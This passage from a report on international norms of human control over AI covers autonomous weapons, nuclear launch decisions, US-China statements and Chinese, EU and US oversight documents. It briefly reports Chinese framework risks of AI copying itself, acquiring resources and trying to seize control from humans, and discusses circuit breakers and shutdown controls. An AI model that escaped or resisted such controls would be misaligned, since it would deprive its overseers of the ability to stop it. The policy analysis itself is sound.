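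Both versions have enough adopters. No CCW party objected to the thin version in September, and the 98 states willing to support or consider a binding protocol are well over a third of the world's states. But those states may not all want the same prohibitions, and they have not yet had to agree on the text of a treaty.

The critical states are those that build autonomous weapons in large numbers or fight with them, which in 2026 means at least the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine. They accept the thin version of the norm, but none of the first four has committed to the demanding one, and Ukraine abstained in the 2024 vote. Britain and France, whose change of position helped the mine ban reach its tipping point in 1997, still hold a middle position. The list of critical states is likely to grow, unlike the one for nuclear launch. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned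 in November that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible, as Deen reports. A promise from a country that builds none today would then matter more, because that country might otherwise have built or bought them.

The evidence of imitation is better here than in the other fields. Governments joined Brazil's statement one after another, and their number rose by more than two thirds in a year. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states had already jointly called for a treaty in 2023, so the later growth may reflect peer pressure. It may also reflect campaigning or the approach of the review conference, and nobody has tested these explanations statistically.

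Governments make excuses, as Israel did, and few openly defend machines that kill without any human control. Russia's position is harder to classify. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, Russia seems to dispute only how the norm applies, since it accepts that humans must have control. But if every state may choose its own form of control, no application of the norm can be wrong. This resembles the American argument about torture, in which officials still accepted the norm in name but interpreted it so that it no longer constrained them.

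The demanding version is therefore probably cascading among states that mostly do not make the weapons, but it has not spread to the states that do. Such a norm can still put pressure on a state outside the treaty, as the mine ban did on the United States, but critics would find it harder to get a state to explain itself over an autonomous weapon. Land mines are easy to recognise, whereas two drones that look identical may differ only in whether someone far away had to approve the target.

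## Human control over nuclear launch and the understandings between the United States and China

A nuclear launch is easier to recognize than an autonomous drone, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. At least four of them have publicly affirmed that humans must decide whether to use these weapons. Yet none of the nine voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject in 2025, and in 2026 the United States and China gave slightly different accounts of their talks on AI.

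### What the norm forbids and what it permits

The norm requires a state with nuclear weapons to leave the decision to use them to a human, but does not require it to keep AI out of its nuclear forces. That decision is one step in the process called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, lists situational awareness, planning, managing forces and carrying out orders as other parts of the process.

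Suppose a state uses AI for all these other functions. One system reads radar and satellite data and reports that missiles are on their way. Another predicts where they will land, and a third recommends a response. The president has six minutes, reads a summary and approves the recommendation. The state has complied with the norm because a human made the decision, even though everything the president knew about the attack came from machines.

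Such reliance is dangerous partly because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a real attack begins on one day in a million, and the warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, it will produce about 100 false alarms and one true alarm. The system is right on 99.99 per cent of days, but only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. A president who has heard only the first figure may well believe an alarm that is probably false.

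RSIS gives other reasons for caution. Developers have little data for training such systems or testing their accuracy, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could corrupt the training data to make the system ignore particular threats. Operators under pressure may also rely too heavily on a recommendation because it seems more objective than a human assessment. But a system that correctly identified an attack two minutes sooner would give the president two more minutes to think, so banning AI from warning systems would not necessarily make an accidental war less likely.

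The norm also does not specify when the human must decide. In peacetime, a leader could switch on a system that would retaliate by itself if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the capital. The leader could then claim that a person had made the decision in advance. Most supporters of the norm would probably reject this claim, but the usual wording does not rule it out.

### How China came to affirm the norm

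The United States, Britain and France set out the norm in 2022, in a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise is fairly broad because "informing" arguably covers warning and advice, so a president who relied entirely on machines for both would not satisfy it.

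The three governments then tried to persuade their rivals to follow. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, called the commitment "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior" and said that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to Techstrong's *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. In the norm life cycle, the United States was acting as a norm entrepreneur.

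China made such a statement six months later, on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The leaders did not sign a treaty or agree on how to check compliance.

China accepted this norm while it was refusing to discuss its arsenal, which makes the statement more impressive. The two countries had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States had publicly asked for the statement, so China may have been responding to the kind of peer pressure that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. It may also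 have agreed because the statement required so little of it.

The 2024 sentence is narrower than the 2022 promise because it applies to the decision itself and does not mention the actions that inform or execute it. In the example of the president with six minutes, China and the United States could both say they had kept their word to each other, but the United States would find it harder to say it had kept its word to Britain and France.

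### The 2025 resolution and its opponents

In 2025, Mexico and other members of the General Assembly's disarmament committee proposed a broader version, as NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported. The resulting resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out those policies. The preamble notes the 2024 American and Chinese affirmation and the French and British policy, and urges other states to make similar declarations.

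The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. Nearly two-thirds of the world's states supported the resolution, but none of the nuclear-armed states whose launch decisions it concerns voted for it.

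The resolution mentions four nuclear powers as having affirmed the principle, and all four refused to support the text. RSIS reports that France, Britain and the United States objected that it did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems, and that China's reasoning was similar. A government might sincerely want humans to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and also want AI to help detect another country's launch. However, the resolution permits at least some uses of AI in command systems, since it requires human control and oversight of these systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".

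China had more reason than France and Britain to object to the resolution's scope. China had affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the resolution covers everything from the first warning to the final order. French and British policy already covered actions that inform and execute the decision.

Other objections concerned who should make the rules and how much a government should reveal. Russia said it was premature for the General Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves. Pakistan argued that the text did not account for differences in how nuclear states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them. Publishing details could be risky for a state with a small arsenal, because an enemy that knew how the state transmitted its orders might try to block them. The Assembly had anticipated part of this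 objection by asking only for voluntary reports "without prejudice to national security".

The United States may also have had a broader reason. On the same day, it voted against a second resolution, on military uses of AI in general, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats said the second text risked "creating a global governance regime". France and Britain neither opposed that text nor abstained on it, so their objection seems to have been specific to nuclear weapons.

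RSIS infers from the vote that nuclear powers believe even a non-binding resolution would create expectations about their behaviour, and that they wanted to prevent this. The inference is plausible, but these states often oppose disarmament resolutions that other countries direct at them. The 118 supporters may also have been voting partly against nuclear weapons in general. The annual resolution supporting the treaty banning nuclear weapons received 119 votes the same day.

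The opposition differed more, with 45 states voting against the resolution on the ban treaty and 12 abstaining, while only 9 voted against the AI resolution and 44 abstained. Many allies of nuclear powers probably opposed the first and abstained on the second, which would suggest that they did not want to be seen rejecting human control. A researcher could check how these allies voted by comparing the two lists of votes.

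Some supporters had a different worry, that a norm about who may decide to use a nuclear weapon could make it seem acceptable for the right person to use one. Zimbabwe (2025) said it supported the resolution "not as a license for any use or threat of use" but as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control" until the weapons are gone.

States without nuclear weapons have continued to call for human control over these weapons. On 4 December 2026, the parties to the nuclear ban treaty did so at the end of a conference in New York. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) puts their number at 75 and notes that the nuclear powers did not attend. The call adds supporters, but most of these countries had little reason to oppose human control.

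### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

Human control came up again when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. On 24 September he said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had earlier written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed new limits.

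The governments then announced a regular dialogue about AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Each describes talks about the technology's risks and benefits, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called an "AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the State Council promised it "in" November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also used "AI" throughout.

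The passages are so similar that the negotiators probably agreed on a common draft and each government then changed the name of the technology. Beijing did not use "super intelligence" in its announcement, although the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, as CBS News reported. The difference would matter if one government later argued that the channel covered only incidents involving systems far more capable than humans.

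Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company lost control of a model that then attacked Chinese computers, the channel would be an obvious place to report it, but neither of the two passages requires the United States to do so or mentions human control.

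The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua attributed the sentence that AI should always remain under human control to Xi alone. It reported Trump's remarks about relations between the countries and about Taiwan, but none about AI. This differs from 2024, when both leaders were the subject of the sentence about nuclear weapons. In 2026 Xi said what China and the United States should do, and the Chinese account does not say that Trump agreed.

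Bessent gave a more specific account of the meeting on CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

The first of these versions covers every military decision, while the others cover only major actions or operations. A nuclear launch would count as a major action, so Bessent's account includes the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons in some form, but it weakens the wording from human control to human involvement. No written statement from either government records the agreement he described.

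Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace" in Shenzhen after the three met. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association reports that the declaration set out no steps for managing those risks, and AI is not among the main points it lists. The three presidents seem to have missed an easy opportunity to add Russia to the 2024 statement.

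The table below ranks these statements by form, from strongest to weakest. With a joint text, each side can quote the other's own words back to it. Matching texts are almost as good if they differ only slightly. A one-sided text commits at most the government that published it, and a government can disown reported speech as a misunderstanding.

| Statement | Form | What it commits a state to |
|---|---|---|
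| Declaration toward Peace, November 2026 | Joint text | China, Russia and the United States will discuss nuclear risks |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Matching texts | China and the United States will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Matching texts with different names for AI | Both will hold talks and set up a channel |
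| Xi's sentence, November 2026 | One-sided text | China supports keeping AI under human control, but no particular act is required |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Reported speech | The United States says it accepts human involvement in military decisions, but China has confirmed nothing |

None of these statements is legally binding. The governments were most specific about human control in the least formal of the 2026 texts. The 2024 statement is still the only one in which both governments put in writing a recognisable duty to keep humans in control.

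Trump and Xi could narrow this gap at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne linked the meeting to tariffs rather than AI. It would help the norm most if both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence about military decisions, with both leaders as its subject.

### The cheap-talk argument

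Sceptics quickly dismissed the Shenzhen meeting. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, wrote that the leaders' agreement probably belonged in the trash. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, thought the meeting could start a longer process but said the world needed "more than diplomatic theater and photo opportunities" (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). Both were discussing the nuclear declaration, but their doubts also apply to promises of human control.

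Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Applied to the 2024 statement, the argument runs as follows:

1. The promise costs a government nothing, because no leader wants to hand the power to launch nuclear weapons to a machine anyway.
2. Rival governments cannot find out whether it is keeping the promise.
3. Nobody would punish it for breaking the promise.
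4. A government that intended to break the promise would therefore make it as readily as one that intended to keep it.
5. So the promise gives rivals no reason to change what they believe or do.

The first premise is plausible for the narrow promise about launch decisions but less so for broader promises. If the nuclear powers had thought the 2025 resolution would not constrain them, they could have voted for it. A sceptic can answer that they accepted the 2024 statement because it constrained them little and rejected the resolution because it would have constrained them more, as one would expect if the argument were right. The vote therefore shows that governments do not regard all non-binding commitments as inconsequential, but it does not show that the 2024 statement was consequential.

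The second premise is nearly true. Officers or engineers might reveal that their government had automated a launch decision, but a rival could not count on them to do so. Neither the 2024 statement nor the announcements of 2026 gave anyone a right to inspect command systems.

Most defenders of public promises dispute the third premise. The political scientist James Fearon argued in the 1990s that leaders who make a public commitment and then back down lose standing with their domestic audiences. He was writing about military crises, but the idea extends to a promise about nuclear weapons. If a president announced that a machine would decide on launches, opponents could quote the 2024 statement, and so could allies who had made the same promise. The General Assembly was quoting it a year later. Officials inside a government might also cite it against a proposal to automate part of the launch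 process.

Recent history gives this reply only limited support. In January 2022, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty affirmed that nuclear war must never be fought. Croucher points out that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. In 2026 China and the United States still let Russia endorse the same sentence. Strictly speaking, Russia had not broken the promise, because it had only hinted at nuclear war. But if the sentence discouraged such hints, it did not do so strongly enough to prevent them.

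In other settings, the cheap-talk argument most often goes wrong at its fourth premise. When two pilots are on a collision course and one radios that she is turning left, the other can believe her because she would gain nothing by lying. A nuclear-armed government, however, is safer if its rival believes it will have a person check an alarm before launching, since the rival then has less reason to panic and strike first. The government benefits whether or not that belief is true, so its promise is weaker evidence than the pilot's.

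A government's promise that humans will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is some evidence that it has not automated retaliation for the sake of deterrence. Such a system is meant to convince enemies that killing the government's leaders would not prevent retaliation, so it can deter them only if they know about it. A government that promises human control gives up this main benefit. The promise is no evidence against automation for the sake of speed, which a government might prefer to hide.

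The sceptics are thus mostly right that rivals learn little from the 2024 statement about each other's command systems. But even if nobody takes it as proof, the statement gives officials an agreed subject for detailed talks. An American general could ask a Chinese one, for example, how many people have to confirm an alarm before it reaches the president. The answers would be harder to invent than a single sentence, especially if officials kept asking over several years. The day before the Shenzhen meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) argued that a commitment by the leaders and clear directives to begin dialogues among experts would be a significant outcome.

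The leaders made the commitment, but Croucher notes that the new nuclear dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. There are small signs that China may be more willing to talk than before. According to the Arms Control Association, Chinese and American officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss American allegations about nuclear testing. Xi's remarks about the Shenzhen meeting also omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their arsenals before China joins arms control talks.

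Public statements deter leaders from openly reversing a position much more than from neglecting it. A president who renounced the 2024 statement would have to explain why, but one who never repeated it would face few questions. The statement's sentence about nuclear weapons does not appear in any of the accounts of the 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi.

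## How Chinese documents state human control

Xi was using existing Chinese policy language, not a phrase made for Trump, when he said in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control. An expert committee under China's science ministry had published almost the same words in 2021, and the government put them into an international initiative in 2023. Later Chinese documents are more specific about the danger, but they differ on who should prevent it.

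### Two words with several meanings

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety from accidents or security against enemies, and translators don't always choose the same English word for it. TC260 is the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards. The official English version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title but as "security" in its commitment to "equal emphasis on development and security".

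*Kekong* means "controllable". Like the English word, it doesn't specify who has control. Before they worried about AI, officials were already pairing it with *anquan*, "secure", in the phrase *anquan kekong*. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to make about three quarters of their information technology "secure and controllable" by 2019, but it suspended the rules after foreign suppliers and governments protested. The National Security Law of 2015 set the same goal for core network technology and critical infrastructure. In both cases, technology was controllable if a foreign supplier could not subvert it through a back door or cut off deliveries. Officials were not yet asking whether the technology itself might act against its users.

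The older meaning of *anquan kekong* still appears in documents about AI. In its 2024 framework, TC260 lists as a safety risk the possibility that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software. A model that runs on Chinese chips but that its own engineers can't stop would be controllable in the older sense but not in the newer one. A Chinese official who calls for *anquan kekong* AI may mean either sense or both, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of a norm of human control.

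"Loss of control" is just as ambiguous. TC260's 2024 framework uses it for ordinary failures, such as a self-driving car malfunctioning after a cyberattack. The 2025 version also uses it for the risk that knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons reaches terrorists. Counting every occurrence would greatly overstate how often Chinese officials write about AI escaping its operators.

### Who must control what

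*Anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable") is one of eight principles that the science ministry's expert committee published in June 2019. Under this principle, AI systems should become more transparent, reliable and controllable, and people should gradually become able to audit and supervise them. The principle does not specify who must make this happen.

The committee's ethical norms of September 2021 are much more concrete and give individual users specific freedoms to claim. Under the norms, people should keep full power to make their own decisions. They should be free to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it and stop the system at any time, so that AI is always under human control.

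Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It says that organisations developing AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not mention the user's freedom to refuse or withdraw. A 2024 report on AI risk by CAICT, a government research institute, highlights the Initiative's call to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer (*人工智能风险治理报告*).

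TC260 wrote its first framework to implement the Initiative, but gave the duty of keeping AI under human control to different people than the Initiative did. The last of the framework's 26 risks is that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". Yet none of the ten guidelines for developers is about being able to stop a system. The sentence on human control is addressed to users in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, who should ensure that AI products "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control", and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

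TC260 matches each risk with technical countermeasures, but the only one it gives for uncontrollable AI is emergency controls on systems in those key sectors. These controls would not cover a model that copied itself out of a laboratory before it was deployed. TC260 comes closer to addressing that danger when it recommends registering systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity and protecting them from the design stage onwards, but it doesn't set the threshold or say whether the protection includes a way to stop the systems.

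Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points cover subjects such as safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development (Basu 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*). The plan includes safety and controllability among its principles and calls for risk assessment and emergency response, but it doesn't mention AI that escapes human control.

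Two months later, version 2.0 of the framework made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote an appendix that calls for "a human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. TC260 also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. This is more specific than the 2021 norms because it proposes a device for stopping a system. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the committee also reorganized its guidelines by the stages of a system's life, instead of addressing each group of actors in turn. That makes it less clear who should carry out the measures.

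In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, TC260 writes that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. The framework keeps the principle of preventing loss of control, but calls promoting innovation the "first priority". According to a report by the state broadcaster CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the government improves rules, standards and monitoring, while companies bear the main responsibility and should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal.

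None of these documents is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first framework a "toolbox". It also notes that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that guides TC260's work on the framework, had not rushed to add binding laws after its rules on generative AI. Those rules took effect in August 2023 and require many public services to pass a security assessment. They exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, although a dangerous model would exist inside a company before it reached the public. The national standard for generative AI services, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025, but its "GB/T" label means it is only recommended. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January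 2026, commits the state to monitor AI risks more closely but doesn't require developers to be able to stop the systems they build.

| Document | Who must control what | Does it name AI escaping control? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance principles, 2019 | No one in particular; systems should become more controllable | No | No |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | People should be able to refuse, leave or stop an AI system | No | No |
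| Global Initiative, 2023 | Developers should keep AI under human control | No | No |
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | Users in key sectors should keep AI products under human control | Yes, as the last of 26 risks | No |
| Action plan, 2025 | No one in particular; AI should be safe and controllable | No | No |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | People should keep the final decision at critical stages | Yes, in a governing principle | No |
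| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Companies should build in safety at every stage | Yes, with a warning about self-improvement | No |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | The state should monitor AI risks and supervise safety | No | Yes |

### What the Chinese versions kept, removed and added

The core duties relevant to the localization test here are to keep highly capable AI under human control and to have humans oversee automated decisions about people. Both remain in the Chinese documents as recommendations. In the 2024 framework, TC260 advises users in key sectors not to rely completely on AI for decisions and to record when they reject its advice, which officials in many countries would recognise as human oversight. The circuit breakers of 2025 resemble an OECD clause, adopted sixteen months earlier, on overriding or retiring harmful systems. The Chinese framework included AI that copies itself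 four months after ministers at Seoul had described it in a statement that China did not sign. This timing doesn't prove that TC260 borrowed from Seoul, since Chinese and Western scientists had jointly warned of the same danger in Beijing that March.

Chinese experts have also defended the duty in local terms, as Acharya's insider proponents do. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing, who links the new principle to threats to human survival and welcomes closer alignment with international norms. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory says the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, whereas a foreign safety researcher would probably have mentioned only humanity's survival.

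The main thing missing is the individual's claim against the state. Suppose a city's software wrongly refuses a woman a benefit. Under the 2024 framework, the city office counts as a user in a key sector, so it should keep the software under human control. She may file a complaint, and the software's supplier should have prepared an explanation of important decisions. But TC260 does not recommend that she be able to make an official reconsider her case, so she has no way to insist on the human control that the office is supposed to keep.

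Chinese law partly fills this gap. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which also covers government bodies, people can refuse a decision that greatly affects them if a machine alone made it, and they can sue if an organisation rejects their request. But the law is much harder on companies than on the state. A company that commits a serious breach risks a fine of up to 5 per cent of its annual turnover. If a government office neglects its duties, its superiors or the regulator order it to correct the failure. The Communist Party also leads the courts that would hear the woman's case.

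The Chinese additions are easier to see. The 2023 Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". The 2024 framework places the risk that AI will seize control directly after the risk that it will upset the "traditional social order" by changing views on employment, fertility and education. TC260 also lists threats to "ideological security". The passages on export restrictions resemble norm subsidiarity in that they concern how a stronger state should treat others, although China is the weaker state only because the United States controls advanced chips.

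These additions give officials other aims to weigh against the duty to keep AI under human control, but none of them cancels the duty or creates an exception to it. If a company can't yet show that it can stop a new model, for example, the duty is a reason to wait, while the "first priority" of innovation is a reason to release the model.

No one can yet show that any decision depends on the duty. Sheehan and Singer find that most of China's binding AI rules have been driven mainly by control over politically sensitive content, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary concerns. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have held back a model because people could not stop it. The Chinese documents pass the textual part of the localization test, but practice may turn out not to follow them.

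### From an initiative to an organisation

China began promoting its principles abroad through the United Nations. Basu reports that China and Zambia co-chair a group of friends of cooperation on AI capacity-building that includes eighty countries and UN entities. The group introduced the Chinese resolution that the General Assembly adopted in July 2024. The 2025 action plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. When world leaders met in New York that September, China presented an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative". Sheehan and Singer describe it as a vague call for other countries to spread AI through their economies as China is doing.

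Li Qiang had also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The countries include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The next day, Xi said the organization answered "the call of the Global South", and UN secretary-general António Guterres called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

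Basu had written two months earlier that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. That judgement is too strong now that 29 countries have signed, but they make up only 15 per cent of the UN's members and are far fewer than had joined the group of friends.

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the founding agreement as a treaty, which gives it a stronger legal form than any of the frameworks. But the aims reported by Xinhua, that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair", do not include controllability, which the 2023 Initiative listed with safety and fairness. The organisation's approach is "people-centered", a term as loose as the G20's "human-centered" in 2019.

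Chinese scholars also tend to emphasise other parts of the programme. In an article in CGAIG's *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a new journal from Fudan University in Shanghai, Li Yan summarises the 2023 Initiative as equal weight for development and security, a balance between innovation and regulation, respect for sovereignty, and inclusiveness. Li's summary omits human control. China seems to stress control with the United States and development with poorer countries, many of which care more about getting access to AI than about stopping it.

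### Three readings of China's motives

On one reading, Chinese officials are really worried about losing control of AI. The best evidence is that they write about it for a domestic audience. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, not at the UN the following week. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it, and ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to do this technical work. The danger has also become more prominent in the documents each year, moving from the last item on a list to a governing principle and then to a warning about self-improving AI.

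This evidence has limits. Both early versions came with official English translations, and TC260 presented the first as a way to carry out an international initiative. Most of the standards that soon followed were about labelling AI-generated content, which is useful for controlling information whether or not one worries about losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer believe that, in practice, China still gives more weight to development than to risk.

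Another reading is that China wants to lead in making global rules. Basu argues that Beijing used to spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment and now also tries to reshape international norms, helped by the American retreat from many of the bodies that write them. The new organisation's seat in Shanghai fits this reading. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, found a similar pattern in China's cybersecurity diplomacy. China acted as a norm entrepreneur, combining socialization with rewards such as technical assistance. They thought its ambition to change the system was modest, because it preferred to work through existing forums and the UN. Founding its own organisation is a bolder step, although the members have pledged to uphold the UN Charter.

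China's desire to lead explains why it makes proposals, but it explains less well why those proposals include human control. Development and sovereignty, the themes Beijing stresses in the Global South, would attract more followers. Human control is more useful for appearing responsible to rich countries. That may be why it featured in Xi's message to Trump, but a wish to appear responsible abroad doesn't easily explain a hundred pages of domestic guidance on AI risks.

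The third reading is that "human control" extends state control. Basu writes that China views AI governance "through the lens of entrenching state control, rather than safeguarding individual liberties". The binding rules on political content and the weakness of individual rights against government bodies support this reading. Sheehan and Singer write that one of the party's fears is AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control".

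*State, Society, and Market* argues that foreign scholars interpret almost anything China does as serving the regime, and so overlook the social and commercial pressures on its AI policy. Its main example is the system for preventing addiction among children, which began with online games in 2005 and spread to video apps and generative AI. Concern for children drove this system more than concern for the regime's survival did, and companies helped to build it. The argument is a useful warning, but rules for children and online content are poor evidence about why officials worry that AI could escape human control.

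The internet regulator can already keep an AI service off the Chinese market, so advising developers to install circuit breakers adds little to its power over companies. This is a better reason to doubt that a desire for state control produced the clauses on human control. The advice would add much more power if the authorities, as well as developers, could operate the circuit breakers.

### How to tell the readings apart

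One leader can have all three motives. A party official may sincerely fear runaway AI, want China to get the credit for preventing it, and assume that the party should be the one to control AI. The readings lead to different predictions only where these aims conflict.

| Hypothetical case | Real concern predicts | A bid for leadership predicts | Extension of state control predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
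| A favoured company's model passes every political test, but its engineers can't reliably stop it | The regulator delays it, even if nobody abroad would find out | The regulator delays it if foreigners are watching | The regulator approves it if officials can cut off public access |
| Other governments write a strict rule on stopping dangerous AI and invite China to join | China joins if the rule is sound | China prefers a text of its own | China joins if the rule leaves its authority at home alone |
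| A ministry's own AI system makes decisions that no official can overturn | The ministry has to fix it | The ministry fixes it if the case becomes an embarrassment abroad | The ministry gets an exemption |

The 2024 Seoul statement is the closest real case to the second row. China declined to sign a text that described AI copying itself, then included the same danger in its own framework. This is consistent with a preference for writing the rules itself, but it also shows that China recognised the danger despite not signing.

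The first row would be the most informative, and the risk-grading standard is a good place to look for evidence. SESEC reports that version 2.0 has five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", based on a system's intelligence, its scale and where people use it. If a standard required the riskiest systems to pass a shutdown test before release, and inspectors checked the results, the norm would affect decisions unrelated to political content. One official told CNR that version 3.0 combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said in the same report that China still urgently needs regular professional testing of safety guardrails.

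## How European Union and United States documents state human oversight

Unlike China's AI safety frameworks, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty. In July 2026, days before this duty was due to take effect, EU legislators postponed it by sixteen months, so nobody has to comply with it yet. The United States has no such law. Its rules for federal agencies changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, but the agencies still have to provide human oversight.

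### From expert advice to Article 14

The European wording goes back to a group of experts whom the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed in 2018. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 set seven requirements, starting with "human agency and oversight". A person "in the loop" could intervene in every decision, a person "on the loop" could intervene during design and monitor the system in use, and a person "in command" could decide whether, when and how to use the system. The experts thought that intervening in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable, and that a system needs more testing and stricter governance when people have less oversight of it.

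The guidelines were voluntary. Harrison (2024), in *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, traces how the Commission turned them into a legislative proposal. A 2020 white paper identified human oversight as a gap in existing law and proposed requiring it for "high-risk" applications. The 2021 draft AI Act listed these applications, including hiring, education, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. These rules require a human overseer for a program that assesses benefit claims, but not for one that recommends films. The Act doesn't apply to military systems.

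Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system, the "provider", to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The organisation that uses the system, the "deployer", appoints the overseers. According to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for their competence, training, authority and support. The guide notes that the 2021 draft was less detailed.

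### What an overseer must be able to do

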